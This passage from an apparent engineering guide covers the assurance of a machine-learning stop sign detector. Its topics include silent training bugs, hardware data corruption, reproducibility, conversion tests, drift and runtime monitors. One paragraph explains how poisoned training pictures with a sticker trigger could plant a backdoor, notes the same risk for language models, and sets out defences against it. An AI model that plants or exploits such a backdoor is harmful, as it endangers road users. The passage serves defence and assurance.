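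Such wrong results made up 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports within a year, almost as many as crashes. Five existing testing techniques together found only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark. The study's own tool then found 23 new bugs. One compiler bug prevented a large language model from learning properly, which its developers could hardly overlook, but a bug that lowers accuracy by half a point would look like the effect of an unlucky random seed.

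Dividing training among many processors creates further opportunities for error. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that detected 11 known and three new silent bugs in distributed training libraries. NVIDIA confirmed the new bugs. In some of the bugs, processors exchanged intermediate results in the wrong order or with the wrong group.

No general check can find all such bugs, because the right output depends on the function, its input and the context (*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, 2026). Comparing two runs avoids part of this problem. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system at ByteDance that compares the intermediate results of two runs bit by bit. Once engineers have removed the harmless variation, the first mismatch is strong evidence of an error near that point. The system diagnosed more than twenty problems in production and cut the search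 time from days to minutes.

Repeating a training run doesn't reveal a bug that both runs contain. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, built a language model whose training anyone can repeat with exactly the same result. During development, they noticed that the gradients, the numbers that determine how training changes the parameters, were slowly growing. One routine had been returning zeros for a whole branch of the calculation, and repeating those steps would have reproduced the zeros.

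### Processors that compute wrongly

A defective processor can return a wrong result without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent this because it protects stored data, not calculations.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites public records from large training runs. Silent data corruption disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta reported six incidents in 54 days on about 16,000 processors, or about one per 144,000 processor-days. At that rate, a team that trains a stop sign detector on eight processors for a week has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of an incident.

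The true rate must be higher, because these figures leave out corruptions that nobody noticed. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the cause is usually a hidden defect that shows only under certain conditions or after long use. A team with one bad chip may therefore have repeated corruptions, so the risk is uneven across teams.

Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training small language models, far more often than real hardware would. Most flips barely changed the final test results, but the parameters always ended up different from those of a fault-free run. Flips in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, did the most damage. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious was an effective remedy. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* likewise found that parameters drifted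 on faulty machines while the training error looked much the same as usual, so a normal training curve is weak evidence that the hardware was sound.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects the most vulnerable calculations and adds only 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. The tests used artificial faults in two small language models, so the figures may not carry over to a detector for camera images.

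For the safety case, a corrupted training run is like an unlucky random seed, because the team still runs the final test on the resulting model. Corruption during the final test is worse, since no later check would catch it. To detect such corruption, the team can run the test on two different machines and compare the results for every image, which takes very few resources.

### What exact reproducibility costs

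Training is exactly reproducible if repeating it gives bit-for-bit identical parameters, and functionally reproducible if repeating it gives models whose test results stay within a stated range. A contract has to define "reproducibility" because suppliers use the word differently. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* calls a run reproducible if the same seed, settings, hardware and software give the same trajectory, and treats bitwise agreement as a separate goal. Donaghy and colleagues use "reproducibility" only for bitwise agreement across different kinds of hardware.

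The computational overhead of exact agreement depends mainly on how much may change between the runs. In 2022, Zhuang and colleagues measured up to 746% extra training time on a single type of processor. Newer methods have much lower overhead. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) replaces only the routine that causes variation, while *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes sums give the same result in any order.

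| What may change between runs | Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replacing a single routine in a small medical model | About 1% more time |
| Nothing | Megatron Core, a library for large language models | 2% more time |
| Nothing | PyTorch's general deterministic setting | 20% to 30% more time |
| Division of the work, maker of the processors | CertiSum | 11.8% to 60.5% more time per step for larger inputs |
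| Division of the work, kind of processor (including ordinary computer chips) | OPEN-1B | 5.2 to 6.8 times the running time |

Even the less demanding kind of exact reproducibility is temporary, because PyTorch guarantees its deterministic setting only for one release on one platform, as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and by then the processors used to train its detector may no longer be sold. Some tools remove single causes of variation. For example, PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that supplies identical batches when the number of processors changes. But the trend towards less precise numbers makes agreement harder. When Rhyner and colleagues divided a language model among four processors instead of two, 18 times as many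 of its outputs changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

Functional reproducibility is possible even when the equipment changes. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026) retrained an open language model with a different library on a different kind of processor. The retrained model matched the original on test data that neither had trained on.

For the stop sign detector, functional reproducibility is enough for acceptance, because the hazard depends on missed signs, not on whether parameters match to the last bit. Exact repetition on one machine is still useful for finding bugs and checking processors. A several-fold increase in running time is justified only if outsiders must be able to prove which data went into the model.

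### Requirements for the detector's training

For the stop sign detector, the requirements might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- Train ten times with different seeds, and report the miss rate of every run, overall and for each fog level. The worst run may miss at most twice as many frames as the median run.
- Choose the release candidate by a rule written down beforehand, using only the internal test data.
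- Record the versions of all scripts, libraries and drivers, the type of processor, the settings, the seeds and any model from which training started.
- Store a fingerprint of every data file, every checkpoint and the released model.
- Have a second engineer rebuild the model from these records on another machine. Its miss rate must lie within the range of the ten runs.
- Before and after each run, let every processor carry out the same 100 training steps. The resulting parameters must agree bit for bit.

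The first requirement is based on a count of frames because a good detector misses too few signs for a comparison between runs. Ten runs show the usual spread but not the worst case. If one run in 100 turns out badly, ten runs have only about a 10% chance of including such a run. If the spread is much larger in fog than in other conditions, the training data probably contain too little fog.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel in an image changes its fingerprint, so the team can prove years later that it still has the same data. The fingerprint doesn't show that the data were good.

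Fingerprints also help detect tampering. Suppose someone adds fifty pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and labels them "speed limit 60". The detector may learn to fail to recognize stop signs with that sticker and still pass every test, because no test picture has one. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points can be enough to plant such a backdoor in a language model. A fingerprint taken before the change would expose it, unless the attacker can replace the fingerprint too. The team should therefore keep the fingerprints in a system that the developers can read but not alter. It should also use a modern method such as SHA-256. The older MD5, which some teams use to compare training runs, is fine for catching accidental changes, but attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint.

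Access rights should follow the same idea. A change to the training data, the labels or the scripts needs a second person's approval, and the log shows who made it. People who can change the training data shouldn't also be able to release a model to the cars. Checkpoints need care as well, because some common file formats can run hidden program code when somebody opens them. Before installation, the factory compares the fingerprint of the model file with the one in the test report. (If the team converts the model for the car's chip, the test report has to name the converted file.)

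These controls do not stop a trusted person from adding bad pictures before the team takes the first fingerprint. The only defence at that stage is reviewing the source of every batch of data, which depends on careful reviewers.

### Whether a training library needs qualification

Safety standards have rules for software tools that help to build a product without becoming part of it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires the team to assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely the project is to prevent or notice such a fault. These assessments determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, the team can point to long successful use, assess how the maker developed the tool, validate it with tests, or use a tool developed to a safety standard.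 For the most critical functions, the standard recommends the last two methods over the first two.

In aviation, DO-178C determines when a tool must be qualified, and its companion DO-330 describes how. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or shortens a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools whose output becomes part of the most critical aircraft software, and the least strict applies to tools that can miss an error but not introduce one.

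By this logic, a training library might need no qualification, because the team tests the model it produces. Developers have long made the same argument about compilers, which translate program text into machine instructions, reasoning that testing the finished program also tests the translation.

The comparison with compiled programs is weaker than it looks, because testers can check a compiled program against a written specification and measure which instructions their tests have reached. A trained model has no such specification, and tests on a sample of pictures easily miss a rare fault. A library bug that makes the detector miss one additional sign in 10,000 would probably not show up in a test with 3,000 signs.

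Even a correct library can produce a model that misses one sign in 10,000. The test has to deal with such errors whatever their cause, and qualifying the library would remove only those caused by library bugs. Nobody seems to know what share of the errors that is. Qualifying all of PyTorch would be an enormous task, and the next release would put the result in doubt.

Whether the training library needs to be qualified should depend on how the safety case uses the training. If the safety case relies entirely on tests of the finished model, with limits that those tests can support, there's little reason to qualify the library. There is more reason if it also relies on how the model was trained. For example, a team might claim that the detector copes with untested kinds of fog because it trained on simulated fog. If a bug in the library switched the simulated fog off, that claim would be false,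 and no test would show it because those kinds of fog were never tested.

The programs that calculate test results need qualification more urgently than the training software, because a fault in them can hide a bad model. They are also small enough to check directly. For example, a team can validate a script that counts missed road signs by giving it 1,000 results with 37 known misses and checking that it reports 37. Libraries that run the model inside the car are part of the product, so they must meet the requirements for ordinary safety software.

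A mathematical proof can show, for example, that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory. Such proofs now take much less work for ordinary library code, because language models can write them and a separate program can check them. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, once took about 20 person-years.

Such proofs could soon cover the code that decodes and scales pictures for the detector. They would establish only the specified properties, so a scaling routine proven free of memory errors can still blur every picture. Proofs about the libraries also cannot show that the model recognises a stop sign, because nobody can formally define what a stop sign looks like in a photograph. They are mainly useful for ruling out one cause when the detector fails.

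### What a buyer can check

Many projects buy or download a trained model, and few suppliers reveal everything about its training. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish models by what the developer discloses, which also determines what a buyer can check:

| The supplier provides | The buyer can check | The buyer can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Access over a network | Answers to test inputs | Parameters, data, training, whether the model has changed |
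| The model file | Also speed and memory use, and that the file stays the same | Data and training |
| The file, the data and the training instructions | Also the content of the data, the labels and any overlap with the test | Whether these data and instructions really produced this file |
| All this, with a fingerprint of every training step | Also the training, by repeating steps | Whether the data and instructions suit the buyer's purpose |

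Very few models reach the last row, and even for those, a spot check provides little assurance. OPEN-1B's training took about 81,000 steps. If a supplier had added undisclosed data to ten of them, a buyer who repeated 1,000 random steps would have only a 12% chance of finding at least one. Donaghy and colleagues therefore hope that many independent people will each repeat some steps until they have covered the whole run. Their method also relies on a proprietary library for the arithmetic, and a fault in that library could affect both the training and the audit.

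Large language models usually belong in the first two rows. If the buyer can reach the model only over a network, even repeating a test is difficult. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that answers vary even at the temperature 0 setting, where the model should always choose the most probable next word. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence, and if a model answers a question dangerously 5% of the time, a tester has to ask it about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. The provider may also replace the model, which would leave a buyer who hasn't agreed on a fixed version using one that nobody on the project has tested.

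In a car project, a language model may be more useful as a tool than as part of the car, for example to suggest labels or write data-loading scripts. The rules for tools then apply. A team that checks every label and tests every script has a good chance of catching the model's mistakes, but one that relies on the model to check its own work has little basis for trusting the result.

### What to demand and what to test

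The buyer should settle the documentation before signing, while the supplier still has a reason to cooperate. For a stop sign detector, it should include:

- the fingerprint of the delivered file, and the name and source of any earlier model from which training started
- the countries, roads, dates, cameras and weather in the training data, and the share of synthetic pictures
- the labelling instructions and the results of label audits
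- the number of training runs, the spread of their results and the rule for choosing among them
- versions of the main libraries, known bugs in them and any hardware incidents during training
- test results as counts of signs and misses for each condition, not only as percentages
- conditions under which the supplier advises against using the model
- a promise to announce every change before delivery, and the right to inspect the records after an accident

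A supplier may withhold some of this information to protect trade secrets. An independent assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement can then inspect the records and confirm specific facts, such as how many different British stop signs the data contain. If the supplier reports a single accuracy figure and can't say how many times it trained the model, it probably chose the best run and doesn't know how much accuracy varies between runs.

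Lewis and colleagues emphasise that a pre-trained model also has to meet requirements derived from the system. Testing the model against these requirements can show the system's engineers that a requirement was unrealistic. The practitioners in the 2025 survey thought that 70% of the properties they had named apply to both language models and traditional models. They considered some properties, including confabulation (making things up) and controllability, more relevant to language models.

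Tests can replace missing information about the training data when the buyer can create the conditions in question. If the supplier won't say whether its pictures included dark fog, the buyer can film 150 stop signs in dark fog and count how many the model misses. If the model misses few, it matters less whether the training data included dark fog. The buyer needs new recordings because the model may have been trained on public ones.

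| Missing information | What a test can replace | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the training data | Performance in every condition the buyer tests | Conditions nobody thought of |
| Quality of the labels | The miss rate against the buyer's own labels | Mistakes about rare kinds of sign |
| Spread between training runs | Nothing, but it matters little while the file stays the same | How good the next version will be |
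| Library bugs and faulty processors | Effects large enough to show in the test | Effects on rare inputs |
| Protection against tampering | Triggers that the buyer happens to try | All other triggers |

Tampering is the hardest risk to rule out by testing, because a trigger can be any sticker, colour or pattern. Further training on the buyer's own pictures may weaken a backdoor, but the buyer has no good way to confirm that it is gone. A second detector from an unrelated supplier helps more, since the same trigger is unlikely to fool both. If the buyer can't get either a second detector or a supplier who will open the records, the car shouldn't depend on that model alone to stop at a junction.

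## Specifying and monitoring the deployment environment

A model that passed its tests on the developers' computers runs under different conditions in the car. A converter rewrites it for a small chip, different code prepares the images, and the roads keep changing after release. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier test results.

### What conversion does to a model's answers

Developers usually train a model in one software library and run it in another, so a converter has to translate it. The converter often also replaces the model's 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which take a quarter of the memory and allow faster arithmetic. This step is called quantization. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If the values in one layer run from −6 to 6, the steps are about 0.05 apart, and smaller differences can disappear. The converter chooses these ranges by running a few hundred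 sample pictures through the model. (Engineers call this calibration, but it has nothing to do with calibrated confidence scores.)

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared individual answers before and after conversion, for four image classifiers on 7,854 photographs and a text classifier on 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision left every answer unchanged. The 8-bit conversions did not. These are five of them:

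| Classifier and converter | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 points |
| ResNet 50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 points |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 points |
| MobileNetV3, LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 points |
| EfficientNet B0, TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 points |

An accuracy check would catch the last two but probably not the first three. In the first row, conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so accuracy hardly changed. For about a hundred more pictures, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

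Where conversion preserved accuracy, the predictions that changed were mostly ones the original model had made by a narrow margin. Conversion should therefore change fewer predictions in a detector that has high confidence on nearly every stop sign than it did in these classifiers. But the detector's confidence is probably lowest in fog and darkness, so conversion is likely to make it miss signs in those conditions.

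Two 8-bit versions of ResNet 50, made by the same converter using different sets of 256 sample pictures, gave different answers on 3.44% of the photographs. A specification should therefore fix the sample pictures as well as the converter's version and settings. Even "32-bit" is ambiguous, because TensorRT's default settings allow a less precise format, which changed nine of MobileNetV3's answers.

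Moving a model to another chip can leave all its answers unchanged. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compares the same 8-bit model on pairs of devices, including chips for cars. The model gave the same answer on both devices for all 1,000 pictures when they used the same routine for 8-bit arithmetic, but for only 958 to 965 when they used different routines. A library update that replaces the routine may therefore change some answers even on the same chip.

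The code around the model can also go wrong. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on moving models to Qualcomm chips, reports that conversion tools may change the order in which image data are stored, which breaks the code that prepares inputs and reads outputs. A later paper with the same short title, *AIPC* (2026), also reports outputs that are all zero or not valid numbers. Faults like these are easy to spot by comparing the outputs, but they can be present even when the conversion finishes without an error message.

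### A conversion test

For the stop sign detector, a test could go like this:

1. Convert the model at full precision. Give the original and the converted model identical prepared pictures, and require the same detections in every picture.
2. Make the 8-bit version and repeat the comparison. Count lost and new detections separately for each slice, such as fog.
3. Add 200 frames from the development data in which the original's confidence score is closest to the detection threshold.
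4. Run the whole component on the car's chip, starting from raw camera frames. Any differences that did not appear in step 2 come from the picture preparation or the hardware.
5. Repeat the release tests on the converted model.

The third step adapts Rane's method of selecting the 200 training pictures that the original model was least certain about. All 40 image conversions that altered at least 0.5% of the answers in the full test also changed at least one answer in this set, while the 27 exact conversions changed none. One LiteRT version changed the answers for 51 of these 200 pictures but for only 10 of 200 random ones. Rane tested classifiers on ordinary processors and graphics cards, so the method still needs to be tested with detectors on a car's chip.

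Teams often use simpler checks. *MobileAgeNet* (2026) reports that a model for guessing people's ages had an average error of 4.8387 years both before and after conversion. Agreement to four decimals makes large changes unlikely, but an average can't rule them out. Other teams compare raw numbers. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) requires a model's outputs in different libraries to stay within 0.0001 of each other. That tolerance would have raised false alarms for Rane's full-precision conversions, whose raw scores differed by up to 0.0045 without changing an answer.

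The 200 pictures can't certify a conversion when the safety limit is one missed sign in 1,000, although Rane concludes that they can certify conversions. They show that answers changed, but only the fifth step shows how many signs the new version misses.

### Operating limits that software can check

The car also has to know whether it is inside its operational design domain. "Good weather" is no use to a program, so each condition needs a signal that the car can measure and a limit. For the stop sign detector, the list might look like this (the numbers are invented):

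| Condition | Signal | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel sensors | At most 30 miles per hour |
| Visibility | Visibility sensor | At least 250 metres |
| Light | Light sensor | At least 10 lux |
| Rain | Rain sensor | At most 10 millimetres per hour |
| Place | Satellite position and map | British roads on the released map |
| Lens | Camera self-test | At most 2% of the picture blocked |

The limits have to allow for measurement error. If the tests covered visibility down to 200 metres and the sensor can read 25% too high, the limit has to be a reading of 250 metres. A missing signal should count as outside the domain. The limit for switching the function on also needs to be slightly stricter than the limit for switching it off, or the function will repeatedly switch on and off in patchy fog. If a driver takes ten seconds to take over, the car covers about 130 metres at 30 miles per hour,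 so it has to detect fog before entering it or slow down first.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from aviation, a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The model's domain includes a cone of permitted approaches, defined by six ranges. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by at most 10 degrees to either side. A program can check all six ranges using position and attitude sensors.

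When the team wrote the limits as numbers, they found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures (64%) lay inside the cone, and they removed the rest. The domain also requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and distinctive markings. The software checked none of these, because the dataset lacks information such as the weather. A specification should list such unchecked conditions and state who is responsible for them, for example the pilot.

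### How inputs and correct answers drift

The deployment environment can change even within its specified limits. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two kinds of drift in hospitals. In dataset drift, the inputs change, as when a laboratory buys new instruments that give slightly different values. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, as when new treatment guidelines alter which patients recover. For road traffic, Reis and colleagues mention new vehicle types and small electric vehicles, which change the inputs. If a government redesigned its stop sign, the correct answer for some pictures would change too.

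A common drift measure is the population stability index. It divides cases into groups and compares each group's share before and after:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Three weeks before the first Covid-19 patient, 953 of 10,159 patients triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 patients did.

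| | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.4% | 20.5% | 0.112 | 0.784 | 0.088 |
| No alert | 90.6% | 79.5% | −0.112 | −0.131 | 0.015 |

The index is about 0.10. Banks use it to monitor credit scoring models and commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change. By that rule, the change would barely warrant investigation, even though alerts more than doubled as a share of patients. But nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

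Small samples cause the opposite mistake. With ten groups and 100 cases in each sample, chance alone gives an index of about 0.2. A team should therefore base the limit on how much its index varies between ordinary weeks.

The index also doesn't show whether the model got worse. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more alerts may have been justified.

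### The sepsis model at new hospitals

The same model has become the standard example of a component that did worse in use than its maker's tests suggested. Epic Systems reported a ranking score of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, using the same measure as for the pneumonia model described earlier, where guessing gives 0.5. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a score of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

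Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set their onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that supports this, in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

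According to TechTarget, Epic replied that the study had skipped the tuning each hospital should do and had picked a threshold that produces many false alarms. The choice of threshold can't explain the 0.63, because the ranking score doesn't depend on a threshold. The objection about tuning has some merit, since results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites scores from 0.47 to 0.83. But Michigan's score was close to the average of 0.65 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

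Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model in 2022. The new model uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new model scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the original scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

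The new sepsis model still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the threshold of 37 could miss far more patients than it expected. Only 13% to 26% of the patients above the threshold had sepsis, so most alerts are still false.

The 60% also excludes some patients, because the new model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the study. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching 42% of all sepsis cases. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

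### Four unchanged systems over two years

The sepsis studies mostly compare different places, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while the models and their thresholds stayed the same.

| System | Ranking score before release | From month six | Calibration slope before release | From month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
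| A, patients getting worse | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis from laboratory values | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D, risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predicted risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.69 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 72%. In the first six months, the slope fell to 0.88 in system A and 0.86 in system B, while the ranking score fell by only 0.01, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking score would have noticed the problem late.

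The decline was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs, such as laboratory values that had not yet arrived, than with changes in the patient population. These signals are available immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses took 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for system C.

The study shows associations in one organisation, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere. It also excluded systems that had been retrained or adjusted, so its results describe systems without maintenance. Still, checking for missing inputs takes little effort. For the stop sign detector, the equivalents of missing inputs are late frames, a partly blocked lens and gaps in the map.

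Monitoring is easier for the car than for the hospital because some correct answers arrive within seconds. For example, if the driver stops at a mapped stop sign that the detector didn't report, the detector probably missed it. The team should sort these probable misses by region, weather and camera version because a stable overall figure can hide a decline in one group, as *TRIAGE* warns about patient groups.

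### Runtime monitors and their fallback

Drift measures look at weeks of data. A runtime monitor has to judge each input or output on the spot. Monitors use several kinds of check:

- **Input range.** The monitor compares sensor readings with the operating limits, as in the landing cone. These rules are simple enough to verify like ordinary code.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The monitor looks for pictures unlike the training data, even if every operating limit is met. Dario and colleagues measure each picture's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and reject the picture if any of them is more extreme than in nearly all training pictures.
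- **Signs of failure inside the model.** A monitor can record which internal values accompany correct detections in training, and reject a detection whose values lie outside those ranges.
- **Output plausibility.** A stop sign that is nine pixels wide at 80 metres should be 18 pixels wide at 40. If the box stays the same size as the car approaches, or disappears for a frame, something is wrong.

The specification also has to state the fallback action that follows an alarm. The car could ignore the frame, rely on the map, slow down, ask the driver to take over or stop. Each option has its own hazards. Stopping in a live lane, for example, can cause the rear-end collision that the limit on needless braking is meant to prevent. The fallback also must not depend on a component impaired by the condition that triggered the alarm. If fog blinds the camera, the fallback should not use that camera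 to steer.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is out of scope. The monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. Out of a million inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
| In scope (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. The share is low because there are so many ordinary inputs that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the unusual ones, not because the monitor is bad.

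Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are correct to about half, while catching every out-of-scope input would hardly change it. At ten frames per second, a 1% rate means six false alarms a minute. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps, but less than it seems, because a low sun that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next.

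Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of alarms to be useful depends on the fallback. If the system only ignores a single frame, ten or eleven wasted alarms for each useful one do almost no harm. If each alarm stops the car, the function is unusable. If each alarm warns a person, that person will learn to ignore the warnings. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes this danger. A monitor requirement therefore needs both a detection rate and a limit on false alarms per hour of driving.

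### How well monitors work on realistic inputs

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the model. The model made an error on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Landing cone | 20.5% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal values of the model | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

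Together, the three monitors stopped half the errors but rejected 40.8% of the pictures. Rejecting that share at random would stop about 40.8% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the pictures they let through. The check on internal values was clearly better than chance, but the check for unfamiliar pictures was barely better.

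This comparison slightly undervalues the landing cone, which is meant to enforce the operating limits whether or not the model is right. The demonstration also used a small detector and deliberately simple monitors. Dario and colleagues say that such monitors still reject too many good inputs for use in safety-critical systems.

The check for unfamiliar pictures did better on damaged ones. In the densest artificial fog, it stopped 96% of the errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of all pictures. Rejecting that many is reasonable for a system that isn't supposed to land in fog. Under medium frosted-glass blur, however, it stopped only 16% of the errors. Because a monitor's result for one kind of damage doesn't predict its result for another, the test needs to include each kind that matters.

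*RAPT* (2026) compares detectors of unusual states in humanoid robots and allows false alarms in only 0.5% of runs. Several detectors that separated normal from unusual states reasonably well overall caught far fewer unusual states under this limit. A supplier's overall score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a monitor. The buyer should ask what share of unusual states the monitor catches at the permitted false alarm rate.

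The design of the test can also flatter a monitor. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports that a pilot test showed ten times the improvement that remained in a stricter evaluation. For the stop sign detector, a fair test would use ordinary drives that the monitor's developers have never seen, together with real out-of-scope recordings. (The next section gives the monitor results for a complete braking system.)

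### Why a better average can hide new errors

When monitoring reveals a problem, the usual response is to retrain the model. Suppose the team tests the old and new detectors on the same 10,000 stop signs (the counts are invented):

| | New model finds the sign | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds the sign | 9,988 | 4 |
| Old model misses it | 7 | 1 |

The new model misses five signs where the old one missed eight, but the old model found four of those five. A driver who passes one of those four every day has learned that the car stops there and may no longer be watching. The improvement is also doubtful. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a 27% chance that the new one would find at least seven of the 11 signs on which they differ.

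In a real case, the replacement sepsis model beat the original on every measure at all four health systems, but it came with a new rule about unreliable scores in the first hour. Patients who develop sepsis before their first blood count, who used to get a poor warning, now get no dependable warning.

A release test should list every sign that the old model found and the new one missed, and somebody should look at each. The team can also keep a regression set of the cases behind past incidents and complaints. Like all test data, these cases must stay out of the training data.

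### What to test again

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, by retraining | All release tests, the choice of detection threshold, the conversion test and the monitors |
| Converter, library or chip | The conversion test, response time and the release tests on the converted model |
| Camera or picture preparation | All release tests, with new recordings, and the checks on input range |
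| Map or decision software | The limits per sign and on needless braking |
| Operating limits, by adding darkness for example | The hazard analysis, the data requirements, all release tests and the monitors |

Monitors are easy to overlook when a model is retrained. A monitor that learned the old model's internal values is not valid for the new model, because retraining changes those values. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise notes that unfamiliar inputs may require changes to the model, its monitor and the safety case together.

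Frequent releases also increase the chance that a model that breaks the limit will pass the test. If a team submits ten such models over two years, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even if each test uses new signs. A team that plans monthly releases should therefore use a stricter test than one that releases once.

### Setting limits on change in advance

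After a bad week, people are tempted to explain a high number away, so the limits should exist before release. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds for programs that examine tissue samples, along with a responsible person for each update, version records and a plan for going back. For the stop sign detector, these might be (again with invented numbers):

| Signal | Warning: investigate | Stop: switch off or go back |
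|---|---|---|
| Mapped stop signs not confirmed, per month | More than 1 in 2,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| Late or missing frames | More than 0.2% | More than 1% |
| Stability index of the confidence scores, by region | Above 0.1 | None, since drift alone doesn't show harm |
| Signs found by the old release and missed by the new one | Any | More than 1 in 2,000 |

Each limit also needs a minimum number of cases. Two missed signs out of 500 exceed the stop limit in the first row, but a detector that exactly met the limit would miss two or more about 9% of the time.

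A warning should lead to a search for the cause before anyone retrains. If the detector misses more signs because the lens heater has failed, training it on misty pictures would hide the fault, and the heater would stay broken. (Regulators have their own rules on which updates need new approval, which the section on standards and laws covers.)

The team can also limit how fast a change spreads. In shadow mode, the new model runs in the cars without controlling them, and the cars record where its output differs from what happens. Reis and colleagues list shadow mode among their triggers for recording data. A hundred cars that each pass 30 mapped stop signs a day will together pass 3,000, although many will be the same signs on the same commutes.

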